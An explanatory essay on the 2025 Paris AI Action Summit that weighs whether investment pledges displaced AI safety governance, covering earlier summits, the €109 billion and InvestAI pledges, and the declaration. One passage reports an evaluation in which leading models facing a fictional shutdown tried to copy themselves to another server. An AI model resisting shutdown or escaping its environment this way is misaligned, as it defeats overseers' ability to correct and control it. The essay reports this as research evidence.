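# Did the Paris AI Action Summit turn AI summits into investment showcases?

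## What the AI summits were for, and what France changed (2023 to early 2025)

The AI summits are a series of international meetings on artificial intelligence that bring together heads of government, ministers, company executives, researchers and campaigners. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and Britain hosted the second in Seoul in May 2024. France hosted the third, the AI Action Summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. The texts that governments and companies sign at these meetings are not legally binding, but the summits can set priorities and deadlines and commission work.

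The Paris summit is often seen as the one that changed the purpose of the series. People remember it for money, chiefly €109 billion for France and the €200 billion that the European Commission planned to mobilise through InvestAI. Critics say it turned a forum for AI governance (the rules, standards, commitments and institutions meant to steer how people build and use AI) into an investment showcase, a summit whose main announcements and stage time serve to attract or display investment in the host's AI industry. This criticism assumes that the earlier summits were governance forums.

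### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The Bletchley summit was about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from such models through misuse or loss of control. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. The governments used soft verbs, writing that they "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" companies to be open about their plans. They also endorsed a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, so even the founding text was not purely about danger.

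The practical results lasted longer than the wording. The UK Parliament's ministerial statement *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023) reports that Britain launched an AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests models, and that companies agreed to independent testing of their next models. Britain also commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, to chair a review of the science of frontier AI. That review grew into the International AI Safety Report.

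The Seoul summit was smaller and partly virtual, and it mostly set tasks to finish before Paris. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 countries and the EU agreed to develop shared thresholds for "severe risks", such as the point at which a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could evade human oversight. They wanted proposals ready to discuss before the French summit. China took part but is not listed as a signatory. Bengio, who had an interim report ready for Seoul, was to deliver the next edition in time for Paris. Ten countries and the EU also signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), pledging to set up safety institutes and a network to link them. The European Policy Centre's *The Paris Summit* lists Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada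 among those that later did so.

The most specific promise came from companies. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sixteen firms, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, China's Zhipu and France's Mistral, promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. Each framework was to state when the risk from a model would become intolerable, how the company would check for that, and what it would do in response. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls such promises "if-then commitments" because a certain safeguard follows if a model reaches a certain capability. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, and companies faced no penalty for missing the deadline.

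### Was there money at the first two summits?

The Bletchley summit came with modest investment, mostly from governments. As it opened, Britain tripled its spending on research supercomputers to £300 million. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* gives safety as part of the reason, and the government's own frontier AI team got priority access to the machines. The UK Parliament statement adds £100 million for AI in health, £118 million for skills, £80 million for AI projects in Africa with Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, and a £32 million philanthropic partnership for the UK Biobank. The total is about £630 million, less than a hundredth of the French figure from Paris, and it overstates the new money because £100 million of the computing funds dated from the previous March.

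The AI Seoul Summit involved even less money. Britain offered researchers up to £8.5 million to work on protecting society from AI risks (UK government, *Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). Fourteen companies signed the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* (2024), committing to "sustaining our investment" in advanced AI without naming a sum.

The British and South Korean governments did announce large investments soon after their summits, but at separate events. Twenty-five days after Bletchley ended, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gathered more than 200 chief executives and investors at Hampton Court Palace and announced £29.5 billion of investment in technology, life sciences, housing and other sectors, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister unveils £29.5bn of investment at historic Global Investment Summit*. On 23 May 2024, the day after the Seoul summit ended, the South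 Korean government announced a 26 trillion won ($19 billion) package for chipmakers at an economic meeting, as Park (2024) reported in *Korea unveils $19 bil. support package for chip industry*.

Both earlier hosts also sought investment, but they kept that effort separate from their summits. France attracted larger sums and announced them alongside the diplomacy.

### The French redesign

The word "Safety" had been dropped from the summit's name well before the Paris meeting. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024, Australian Government copy), leaders including those of the United States and Britain already looked forward to the "AI Action Summit" and listed innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as goals. France then decided what the new name meant. In *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli interprets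 "action" as getting people to adopt AI.

The organisers split the work into five themes: public-interest AI (data, models and tools for general benefit), the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety, the whole subject at Bletchley, was now one of the topics under "trust", along with disinformation, cybersecurity and discrimination.

The guest list grew as well. Bletchley had a cap of 100 people from 30 countries, while Caroli puts Paris at more than 1,000 people from more than 100 countries. Other counts are a little lower. *AI Action Summit*, a diary of the event by the trade association techUK, reports over 800 contributors at the opening. Caroli says the expansion made consensus much harder to reach and helped France attract interest and investment.

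The AI Action Summit's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* sets out a six-day official programme. A scientific conference came first, followed by a weekend on culture, a public forum at the Grand Palais on 10 February and the leaders' session there on the 11th. Also on the 11th, a separate Business Day took place at Station F, a large start-up campus across town, where companies and investors were to show products and discuss the sector's financial outlook. The kit has four pages on France's attractions (start-ups that raised €1.9 billion in 2024, plentiful nuclear electricity, a bill to speed up permits for data centres) before it lists the summit's aims. France was plainly promoting itself, but the three numbered aims are wider access to AI, a smaller environmental footprint and inclusive global governance, and they don't include attracting capital to France.

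### What happened to the safety work due in Paris

The press kit also promised that the summit would "take stock" of companies' voluntary safety commitments. This was the natural conclusion of the Seoul process. In a UK government press release from May 2024, one signatory had looked forward to discussing its framework "alongside other companies" in France. But the commitments were not reviewed on the main stage. Caroli found that many signatories had done what they promised, but none presented a framework at the event, and they used their time to show new tools. Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet also complain that the programme left out any follow-up, in *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), an essay for the British defence institute RUSI.

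Companies had a mixed record on the frameworks. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, welcomed new ones from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI in the run-up to the summit. After the deadline, a civil society tracker judged that six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. In its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the AI evaluation group METR includes Mistral among the signatories without a framework, which was awkward for the host because the organisers held up the French company as a national champion.

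By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier AI safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), which the group keeps up to date. Ten of the twelve were among the original sixteen signatories. More than half of the twelve announced their policies during 2025, according to an update to Bengio's report, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The Seoul deadline therefore probably had some effect, even without a session in Paris to enforce it, although some of these companies might have published anyway.

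Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the quality of all twelve documents against 65 weighted criteria, from how a company identifies risks to who inside it is responsible for them. The scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. Campos contributed to both this study and the RUSI essay, so the two criticisms are not independent.

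The International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, on time and with the backing of 30 countries, but the summit gave it little prominence. *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, says it was "quite literally pushed into a back room". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended, gives the same account in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), and Wildeford describes one side event among many. All three writers care about AI safety and were angry. But a summit report from AI for Good, an ITU programme with no such grievance, also found Bengio's safety report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that preferred tools to rules. The next edition appeared in February 2026.

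Ó hÉigeartaigh adds that groups hastily arranged sessions on security threats and company frameworks in hotels around the city, but overstates the case in concluding that the summit had "excised" discussion of risk. The OECD hosted three official side events on 11 February, with risk management and standards on the agenda, according to its page *Shaping the Future of AI Governance*. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn reports being impressed at the side events by how deep and varied safety research had become. Safety was widely discussed in Paris that week, but away from the heads of government at the Grand Palais, who would have had to act on it.

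The clearest loss concerns severe-risk thresholds. Governments had said in Seoul that they would bring proposals for these thresholds to Paris. Caroli's list of concrete actions from the Paris declaration, the closing statement that the United States and Britain declined to sign, covers public-interest AI, the environment and jobs but includes no thresholds.

### The organisers' reasons

Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy, led the preparations. She holds a doctorate in AI and once ran the mobile-phone industry's global association. She argued mainly for giving more countries and people a say in AI. According to the press kit, only seven countries take part in all the major international AI initiatives, while 119 take part in none, and more than 700 people had joined the summit's working groups. This is a fair criticism of Bletchley's guest list, but Paris only partly addressed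 it. Konstantinos Komaitis reports in DFRLab's *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts* (2025) that civil society groups struggled to get tickets, that leaders met behind closed doors and that governments alone shaped the final text.

Bouverot also wanted to discuss how people already use AI. "We don't want to spend our time talking only about the risks," she told AFP (carried by The News International). Her focus included harms as well as benefits, and she opened the summit with a warning about AI's environmental impact, as Milmo (2025) reported in *‘Engine of inequality’*. Others had wanted this shift earlier. During the Bletchley summit, Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, asked whether a faulty algorithm that costs an old man his health plan is not existential for him. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* found general agreement that Paris had made more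 room for competing visions of AI. However, Ó hÉigeartaigh noticed that discussion of current harms was also muted, which makes it hard to argue that they had replaced speculative ones.

As for new company pledges, Bouverot thought there were enough already and preferred to make the existing ones fit together.

Critics most often quote the phrase "science fiction". Bouverot wrote in the press kit of "a shift from science fiction to reality", and she made the same point in her opening address, citing Marie Curie on understanding in place of fear. Campos and Touzet noted that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". None of these lines mentions human extinction or loss of control. Ó hÉigeartaigh heard the address as a dismissal of existential risk, and an interview Bouverot gave shortly before the summit suggests he was right. She said Bletchley had come at "a bit of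 a science fiction moment", and explained that the agenda did not mention the possibility of an AI system escaping human control because "there's no evidence of that risk today".

She did not dismiss risk in general, telling French Tech Journal's *Special Envoy*, "We need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks." But the claim of "no evidence" was already wrong. In December 2024 the testing group Apollo Research had placed leading models in a fictional scenario where they faced shutdown, and some tried, without success, to copy themselves to another server. The set-up was artificial and how much it proves is debatable, but it is still evidence. In the same weeks, Bengio was saying that the possibility could no longer be dismissed as fiction.

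### Three tests

Giving the Safety Report a worse room does not by itself show that Paris became an investment showcase, or that money displaced safety. The charge holds only if three things are true.

1. **Headline announcements.** Investment pledges have to have been the main news of the summit, and it matters how much of the money was new and how much of it ever turned into anything.
2. **Governance output.** Paris has to have produced less than Bletchley and Seoul did, counting what it added as well as what it dropped.
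3. **Cause.** The investment drive has to have brought about the loss. A new American administration, or governments that had tired of the subject, could have emptied the safety track without a single euro on the table.

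## The investment pledges made at Paris and what became of them

Investment was the main news of the Paris summit before it opened. On Thursday 6 February 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a data centre in France that could reach one gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. President Macron's office put the cost at €30 to 50 billion, according to the Tunisian business magazine Managers. On Sunday 9 February, Macron told a television interviewer that France would receive €109 billion for AI in the coming years from the Emirates, American and Canadian funds and French companies. He presented it as France's answer to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre programme led by OpenAI, AFP reported in *France to invest 109bn euros in AI, Macron announces at Paris summit* (2025). "It's the same ratio," he said (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He was about right by population, since the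 pledges come to roughly $1,600 per person in France and $1,500 in the United States.

Macron returned to the figure on 10 February in his speech closing the first day at the Grand Palais, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). He used the speech to sell France to investors, offering 35 sites for data centres and a surplus of mostly nuclear electricity, of which France had exported 90 terawatt-hours the year before. He said that his "good friend" across the ocean said "drill, baby, drill", but that in France investors could "plug, baby, plug". He also promised to handle permits the way France had handled the rebuilding of Notre-Dame, with a fixed deadline, shorter procedures and one person in charge.

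He left regulation and the public interest for the next day's session with heads of government. He told the hall that investors had to "choose Europe and France for AI" and that "this is exactly what this summit is about". The remark strongly supports critics who saw the summit as an investment showcase, but he was speaking to a room full of investors. In the same speech, he called the summit a wake-up call for European strategy and promised to keep defending copyright and protecting children.

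The News International's *Macron beats French investment drum ahead of AI summit* said the announcements "could have been confused with" Choose France, Macron's yearly investor conference. If anything, this understated their scale. The French Foreign Ministry's *Choose France 2025* reports 178 announcements at that conference since 2018, worth a total of €46.9 billion, and the investments claimed at the AI summit in one weekend came to more than twice that amount.

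### What the €109 billion was made of

Stargardter, reporting for Reuters, lists many of the large pledges. Managers gives the terms of the pledge by Brookfield, a Canadian asset manager. Capacity Media's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance* adds a pledge by the French telecoms group Iliad.

| Investor | Sum | Purpose | Already announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
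| United Arab Emirates | €30–50 billion | One-gigawatt AI campus | Yes, four days before the summit |
| Brookfield | €20 billion by 2030 | AI infrastructure, including €15 billion for data centres | No |
| Fluidstack (AI cloud company) | €10 billion, first phase | Supercomputer | No, but only a memorandum of understanding |
| Amazon | €6 billion by 2031 | Cloud infrastructure | Partly: over €1.2 billion pledged in May 2024 |
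| Digital Realty | Up to €6 billion | Data centres in Paris and Marseille | Unclear |
| Apollo | $5 billion (€4.8 billion) | Energy for AI | Unclear |
| Iliad | €3 billion | AI infrastructure | Unclear |
| Equinix | €630 million | Data centres in Paris and Bordeaux | Unclear: part of a €750 million pledge |
| Mistral | "Several billion" | Its own data centre | No |

The Emirates and Brookfield together account for €50 to 70 billion of Macron's €109 billion total, or 46 to 64%, depending on where in its range the Emirati pledge falls. Without Mistral, the pledges in the table add up to about €80 billion at the low end and €100 billion at the high end. Macron's total therefore probably counts the Emirati money at or near its maximum, although smaller pledges missing from the table could explain some of the difference.

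Amazon's is the only pledge that clearly predates the week of the summit, so recycled pledges were a smaller problem than conditional ones. Much of the money was pledged with phrases such as "up to", "first phase" and "by 2031", which describe plans that a company can shrink or drop if demand falls or a grid connection comes late.

Most of the €109 billion was for data centres, and it was not French state spending. Macron called it private investment, but that is not quite accurate, because MGX, the Emirati fund behind the campus, is backed by the Abu Dhabi state, and France's public investment bank, Bpifrance, is one of its partners in the project.

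### The French sites

Almost a year later, the Ministère chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique published the French government's own stocktake, *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). It reported that the list of suitable sites had grown from 35 to 63 and that developers had secured 26 of them. Of the 13 developers that had made announcements at the summit or at Choose France events, more than three-quarters had secured a site or were securing one. Developers were looking for 28.6 gigawatts of power in total and had both a site and a grid-connection commitment for 5.8 gigawatts, about a fifth.

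This is real progress for a single year, but only on land and electricity. The ministry did not say how much money had been spent or name any finished data centre. Fluidstack had set the earliest target on Stargardter's list, which was to have a supercomputer running by 2026.

The Emirati campus is now planned for Fouju, a village south-east of Paris with 650 inhabitants and an annual budget of €650,000. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears*, an AFP report from June 2026, describes a €50 billion project of 11 buildings, each 20 metres high, with a power demand of about 850 megawatts. MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chipmaker Nvidia are paying for it. Sixteen months after the Notre-Dame speech, the developers were still consulting the public. The regional environmental authority had called the scale "extraordinary", a local association had objected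 to the 613 backup generators, and around 100 people had held a protest picnic. The mayor supported the project, partly because of the tax revenue. The backers expect to complete the first phase in 2028.

Brookfield has made more progress through Data4, a data-centre company it owns. Data4 confirmed in June 2026 that it would go ahead with a €5 billion, 700-megawatt campus at Escaudain in northern France, according to Telecompaper's *Data4 confirms EUR 5 bln data centre project in Hauts-de-France*. It will build the campus's four data centres over several years.

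Meanwhile the pledges kept growing. At Choose France on 1 June 2026, Brookfield raised its total from €20 billion to €30 billion, and MGX and Bpifrance said they would soon pick a second site, worth about €7.5 billion. The Japanese group SoftBank promised an initial €45 billion by 2031, more than any investor pledged at the AI summit except perhaps the Emirates. Reuters' *Factbox-Major investment pledges at Choose France summit* puts the day's foreign investment at €93 billion across all industries. These totals can't simply be added to the €109 billion. ActuIA, a French AI news site, lists Brookfield's original €20 billion again among the 2026 announcements, and classes SoftBank's wider plan of up to €75 billion as conditional. Still, investors would not have raised their offers if they had lost interest in France after Paris.

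The French state was slower to act on its own commitments. In his speech Macron had promised to raise the number of AI and data specialists trained each year from 40,000 to 100,000. A review quoted in a parliamentary question in the Assemblée nationale found that measures on training and on spreading AI through the economy had largely not been implemented. The national AI strategy had no coordinator between July 2025 and March 2026.

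### The EU's €200 billion

On 11 February Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, launched the €200 billion InvestAI initiative in Paris. Three-quarters of the money came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a group of more than 60 companies convened by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst. The group's investors had earmarked €150 billion for AI in Europe over five years, and von der Leyen said the EU would add €50 billion.

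Even that €50 billion was a target for raising money from several sources, and the European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) lists no new public money. The initial funding was to come from existing programmes, namely Digital Europe, Horizon Europe and InvestEU. Member states could add some of their EU regional funds, and the EU budget would absorb part of the risk for other investors. The Commission also mentioned €10 billion of public support for "AI factories", smaller computing centres attached to Europe's supercomputers, but that scheme predated InvestAI.

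The most concrete part of InvestAI was a €20 billion fund for four AI gigafactories, very large computing centres for training AI models. Each would have around 100,000 advanced chips, about four times as many as an AI factory. By the time the EU invited bids on 30 July 2026, the plan had grown to seven sites and €30 billion. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) lists three sites with at least 100,000 chips and four with at least 75,000.

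Reports of the public share differ widely, from €1 billion to €10 billion, but the figures fit together:

- **€1 billion** is the only firm EU commitment. It comes from the current budget, which ends in 2027.
- **€5 billion** is the EU contribution given in Le Monde Informatique's *L'UE lance un appel à projets pour créer jusqu'à 7 gigafactories*. It includes another €4 billion that depends on the next EU budget.
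- **€10 billion** is the upper limit for EU and national money together in ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026), because member states have to at least match the EU's share. Private investors are supposed to supply the other €20 billion.

If governments do match the first billion, firm public money comes to about €2 billion, or 1% of the sum announced in Paris.

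None of this pays for construction, either. According to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), the EU and member states promise to buy computing time once a gigafactory is running, and the EU's purchases cannot exceed 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. The private partners must finance the building, though the promised purchases give them some guaranteed income to show their lenders. This protects taxpayers from paying for a site that never opens, but it also means that the gigafactories need other big customers. The rules allow these to be American cloud companies, which is odd for a project that von der Leyen has presented as essential to Europe's independence.

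### Delays to the gigafactories

The EU has not yet chosen any gigafactories. EuroHPC JU, the joint European supercomputing body that runs the competition, had planned to invite bids in "February 2026 or later" (*FAQs AI Gigafactories*) and did so at the end of July. Bids are due by 12 November. The winners are due to be selected in early 2027 and to begin operations within 18 months of selection (EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026)).

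In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December. It had received no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026), but the original deadline was still three weeks off, and consortia have little reason to submit early. Companies did want to build gigafactories. A French consortium called AION was seeking a one-gigawatt site (Dosi, *Gigafactory IA in Europa*, 2026). In November Nokia, Telia and three other firms announced a joint Nordic-Baltic bid (Stan, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, 2026).

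The second delay came on 5 November, 21 months after von der Leyen promised "unprecedented capital". EuroHPC JU postponed the deadline for one of the two lots to 4 February 2027, to give member states time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. The other lot kept its December deadline, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

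Construction was to begin in 2027, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*, and Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for opening. Both dates come from the July timetable and will be hard to meet for the sites in the postponed lot.

### Did Paris change Brussels' mind about regulation?

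The investment pledges came with a softer tone on regulation. Macron said at the Grand Palais that Europe would simplify its rules and had to "synchronize with the rest of the world". Von der Leyen defended the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, as one set of rules in place of 27, but she also promised to cut red tape. On the day she spoke, the Commission adopted a work programme that listed the proposed AI Liability Directive for withdrawal. The directive would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation in court. The Commission said it saw no prospect of lawmakers agreeing on it.

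In November 2025 the Commission went further and proposed delaying a central part of the AI Act, the obligations for "high-risk" systems such as those that screen job applicants. These were due to apply from August 2026. Under the proposal they could take effect as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

This retreat seems to have begun before Paris, so it probably wasn't caused by pressure from the American vice-president, JD Vance, who attacked European rules from the summit stage. A work programme for the whole Commission takes much longer than a morning to prepare. France, Germany and Italy had already resisted binding rules for general-purpose models in November 2023, while the AI Act was still under negotiation. The Commission presented the AI factories in January 2024. That September, Mario Draghi, the former Italian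 prime minister, delivered a report on Europe's lagging economy in which he listed regulation among the obstacles for technology companies. On 29 January 2025, less than two weeks before the summit, the Commission published its Competitiveness Compass, an economic plan that included simpler rules and AI gigafactories.

The Paris summit mostly showcased a turn toward investment that was already well under way. It may have sped that turn up a little, since a summit gives officials a deadline for having something to announce, and the €200 billion pledge was announced there. The case that the summit had a lasting effect on the AI Act is weaker. The Commission justified the later delay mainly by saying that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready, a problem unrelated to the summit.

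## The Paris declaration, the American and British refusals, and the verdicts on the summit

France and India released the Paris declaration on 11 February 2025, the day after Macron's pitch to investors, and the two have little in common. Investment comes up once in the text, in a line about sharing knowledge on sustainable AI systems. In the rest of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), the signatories set out six priorities:

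- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- conditions in which innovation can thrive without market concentration
- uses of AI that improve work and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable for people and the planet
- stronger international cooperation on governance

Three actions go with these priorities. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator to support shared data, models, audits and computing power. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, run with the International Energy Agency (IEA), and backed a network of observatories to study AI's effect on jobs. Details were scarce, and although all the EU's member governments had approved the text by 6 February, Italy put on record that it did not yet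 know enough about the platform to decide whether to join, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025).

The Paris declaration has three sentences on trust and safety. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, "note the voluntary commitments launched there", and promise to keep working on information integrity and transparency. They make no new commitment on dangerous capabilities and do not mention the "catastrophic" harm that governments had warned of at Bletchley.

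Most counts of the signatories fall between 58 and 64, and they differ partly because people counted different things. The copy of the declaration on the Canadian prime minister's website lists 58 countries, plus the EU and the African Union Commission, for a total of 60. Another list has 73 entries because it includes 15 organisations, among them UNESCO and the AI company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and omits Cambodia. Governments may still have been signing after the first reports, since Deccan Chronicle's *AI Paris Summit launches platform to address digital divides* gave the total as "60 signatories so far". Later signatures could explain why Climate Action reported 63 and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gave 64, but neither list accounts for those figures.

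### The American refusal

Vance told the leaders at the Grand Palais that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. The transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025) has him making four main points:

1. **American leadership.** American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States wanted to be other countries' preferred partner. The most powerful systems would run on chips designed and made in America.
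2. **Regulation.** Too many rules could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Vance criticised two EU laws, the Digital Services Act on online content and the GDPR on personal data, and said America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies.
3. **Speech.** AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and American AI would not become a tool for censorship.
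4. **Jobs.** AI would make workers more productive and would never replace them.

He said the AI future would be won by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety". He also suspected large companies of asking for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. Without naming China, he warned against partnering with authoritarian regimes that export cheap, subsidised technology.

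None of the four points is an objection to a particular line of the declaration, which imposes no regulations. Parts of the text are even close to Vance's position. Tasioulas, Cofone and Green point out in *The Paris AI Summit*, an essay for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, that the signatories, like Vance, wanted AI to benefit workers and worried about a few companies dominating the market.

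The US government did not immediately explain why it had not signed, Stargardter reported, so accounts of its objections are second-hand. According to CSIS, American officials reportedly disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A source close to the organisers instead told reporters that the refusal was expected because Washington resists strict regulation (PYMNTS). The first account fits the text better, because the declaration has both "inclusive" and "sustainable" in its title and contains no strict regulation.

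### The British refusal

Britain complained that the declaration did too little. Downing Street said it lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Five months later the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) repeated both reasons in a letter to another member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain agreed with much of the declaration and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity. So environmental language, reportedly an obstacle for Washington, was not one for London. Neither country signed the additional statements on labour and military AI, according to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

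Many observers did not believe the official reason. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, told the BBC it was hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with (BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). There are two main rival explanations.

One explanation for Britain's refusal is that it followed the United States. Jeni Tennison, who runs the non-profit Connected by Data, wondered in Computer Weekly whether the government was "simply trying to stay on the good side of Trump and US investors". A Downing Street spokesman denied it, saying "This isn't about the US" (LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025)). UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it meant Britain could still work closely with American partners.

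The other explanation is domestic. In *The UK in the AI regulation debate*, Critch and Luke argue that the Labour government had put growth first from the start. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, treated light regulation as a competitive advantage, and ministers had commissioned the plan before Donald Trump won re-election. This is good evidence about Britain's AI policy, but it explains the refusal less well. Critch and Luke describe the declaration as a call for regulation, but it contained no rules, so a government that wanted light regulation had little reason to reject it on those grounds.

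Britain's official reason for not signing deserves more credit than it got. The declaration does avoid hard security questions, and within days of the summit Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which suggests that the concern was genuine. But signing such a thin text would have committed Britain to little, and it had signed soft declarations before. On the day of the refusal, a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told Reuters that discussions were still continuing. The American refusal probably made it easier for Britain to refuse, whether or not anyone in Washington asked it to.

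The United States seems to have thought the declaration contained too much governance, while Britain said it contained too little. Neither government cited the investment pledges as a reason for not signing. Vance was at least as keen on building as Macron was, and Britain was also courting AI investors. Both countries would probably have refused to sign even if France had announced no data centres. Both signed the New Delhi declaration at the next summit.

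### A "missed opportunity", but for what?

Bengio, Oxford's ethicists, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch all used the phrase "missed opportunity" about the Paris summit, but they did not mean the same thing by it. AlgorithmWatch put a question mark after the phrase.

Bengio thought the summit had missed an opportunity to deal with severe risks. He wrote on X that the science called for world leaders to take those risks "much more seriously" (Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit*). The Future of Life Institute, which had organised a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in training the largest models, went further and urged countries not to sign the declaration because it was vague and unambitious. Britain gave a similar reason for not signing. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, complained that the process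 begun at Bletchley had been "guillotined" in Paris (quoted in MacCarthy (2025), *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*). The RUSI essayists shared this view. Their criticism of the declaration itself is strong, because the text does not mention the severe-risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul to work on.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is often placed in the same group, but his statement is broader. In the version published by Anthropic, he wanted three subjects at the top of the next summit's agenda. The first was keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian countries, including through control of the chip supply chain, a position close to Vance's. The second was security risk, from biological weapons to AI systems acting on their own. He wanted governments to enforce openness about companies' safety plans, which the Seoul commitments had left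 voluntary. The third was economic disruption. He thought AI could have the combined abilities of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly would by 2030, so putting these subjects off for a year used up much of the time available.

Other critics were more concerned with harm that AI was already doing. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, said the declaration offered no tools for holding technology companies accountable and failed to build on earlier safety commitments. The AI ethicist David Leslie told Euronews (2025) that the summit should have spent more time on fair trade between large technology companies and smaller countries, and on access to computing power in the Global South. Christy Hoffman, who leads the union federation UNI Global Union, warned in remarks for the summit that AI was likely to displace many millions of workers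 within five years.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *AI Action Summit in Paris*, come closest to calling Paris an investment showcase. They run AlgorithmWatch, which campaigns on the social effects of automated systems. They objected to the investment itself, whereas most of the other critics could have accepted the €109 billion if a stronger agreement had come with it. In their view, Europe was copying the American belief that AI has to be bigger to be better, an approach that uses up water and energy, relies on badly paid data workers and benefits a few companies. But they credited the summit with bringing AI's environmental impact into international politics.

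The Oxford ethicists welcomed the move away from existential threats and towards human rights, sustainability and work. They regretted that the leading democracies could not agree on a common approach to regulation. However, the declaration is hardly firmer on the subjects they prefer, and commits no one to do much about them. It offers a network of observatories for jobs, and a discussion and another observatory for the environment.

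Some people approved of the change outright. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, praises Vance's speech as a rejection of cautious European regulation. It describes the earlier summits as gloomy affairs where opponents of innovation tried to slow AI down. That description is hard to reconcile with the "pro-innovation" language that governments signed at Bletchley.

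MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, had a narrower reason to be pleased. He considers human extinction a speculative distraction and wants governments to test models for dangers he regards as real, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. He regretted the American and British refusals because the two signatures would have confirmed that existential risk was off the agenda. But he gives Paris too much credit for a "refocus" on these dangers. The declaration mentions neither biological weapons nor cyberattacks, and his best example of the new focus, the renaming of the AI Security Institute, was the British government's decision.

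Company leaders disagreed as well. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the summit that "the biggest risk could be missing out", and Arthur Mensch of Mistral wanted the world to adopt AI faster. Sam Altman of OpenAI noticed a "very different energy" from Bletchley and Seoul. He said people were excited and thought they might be able to work out how to make the technology safe.

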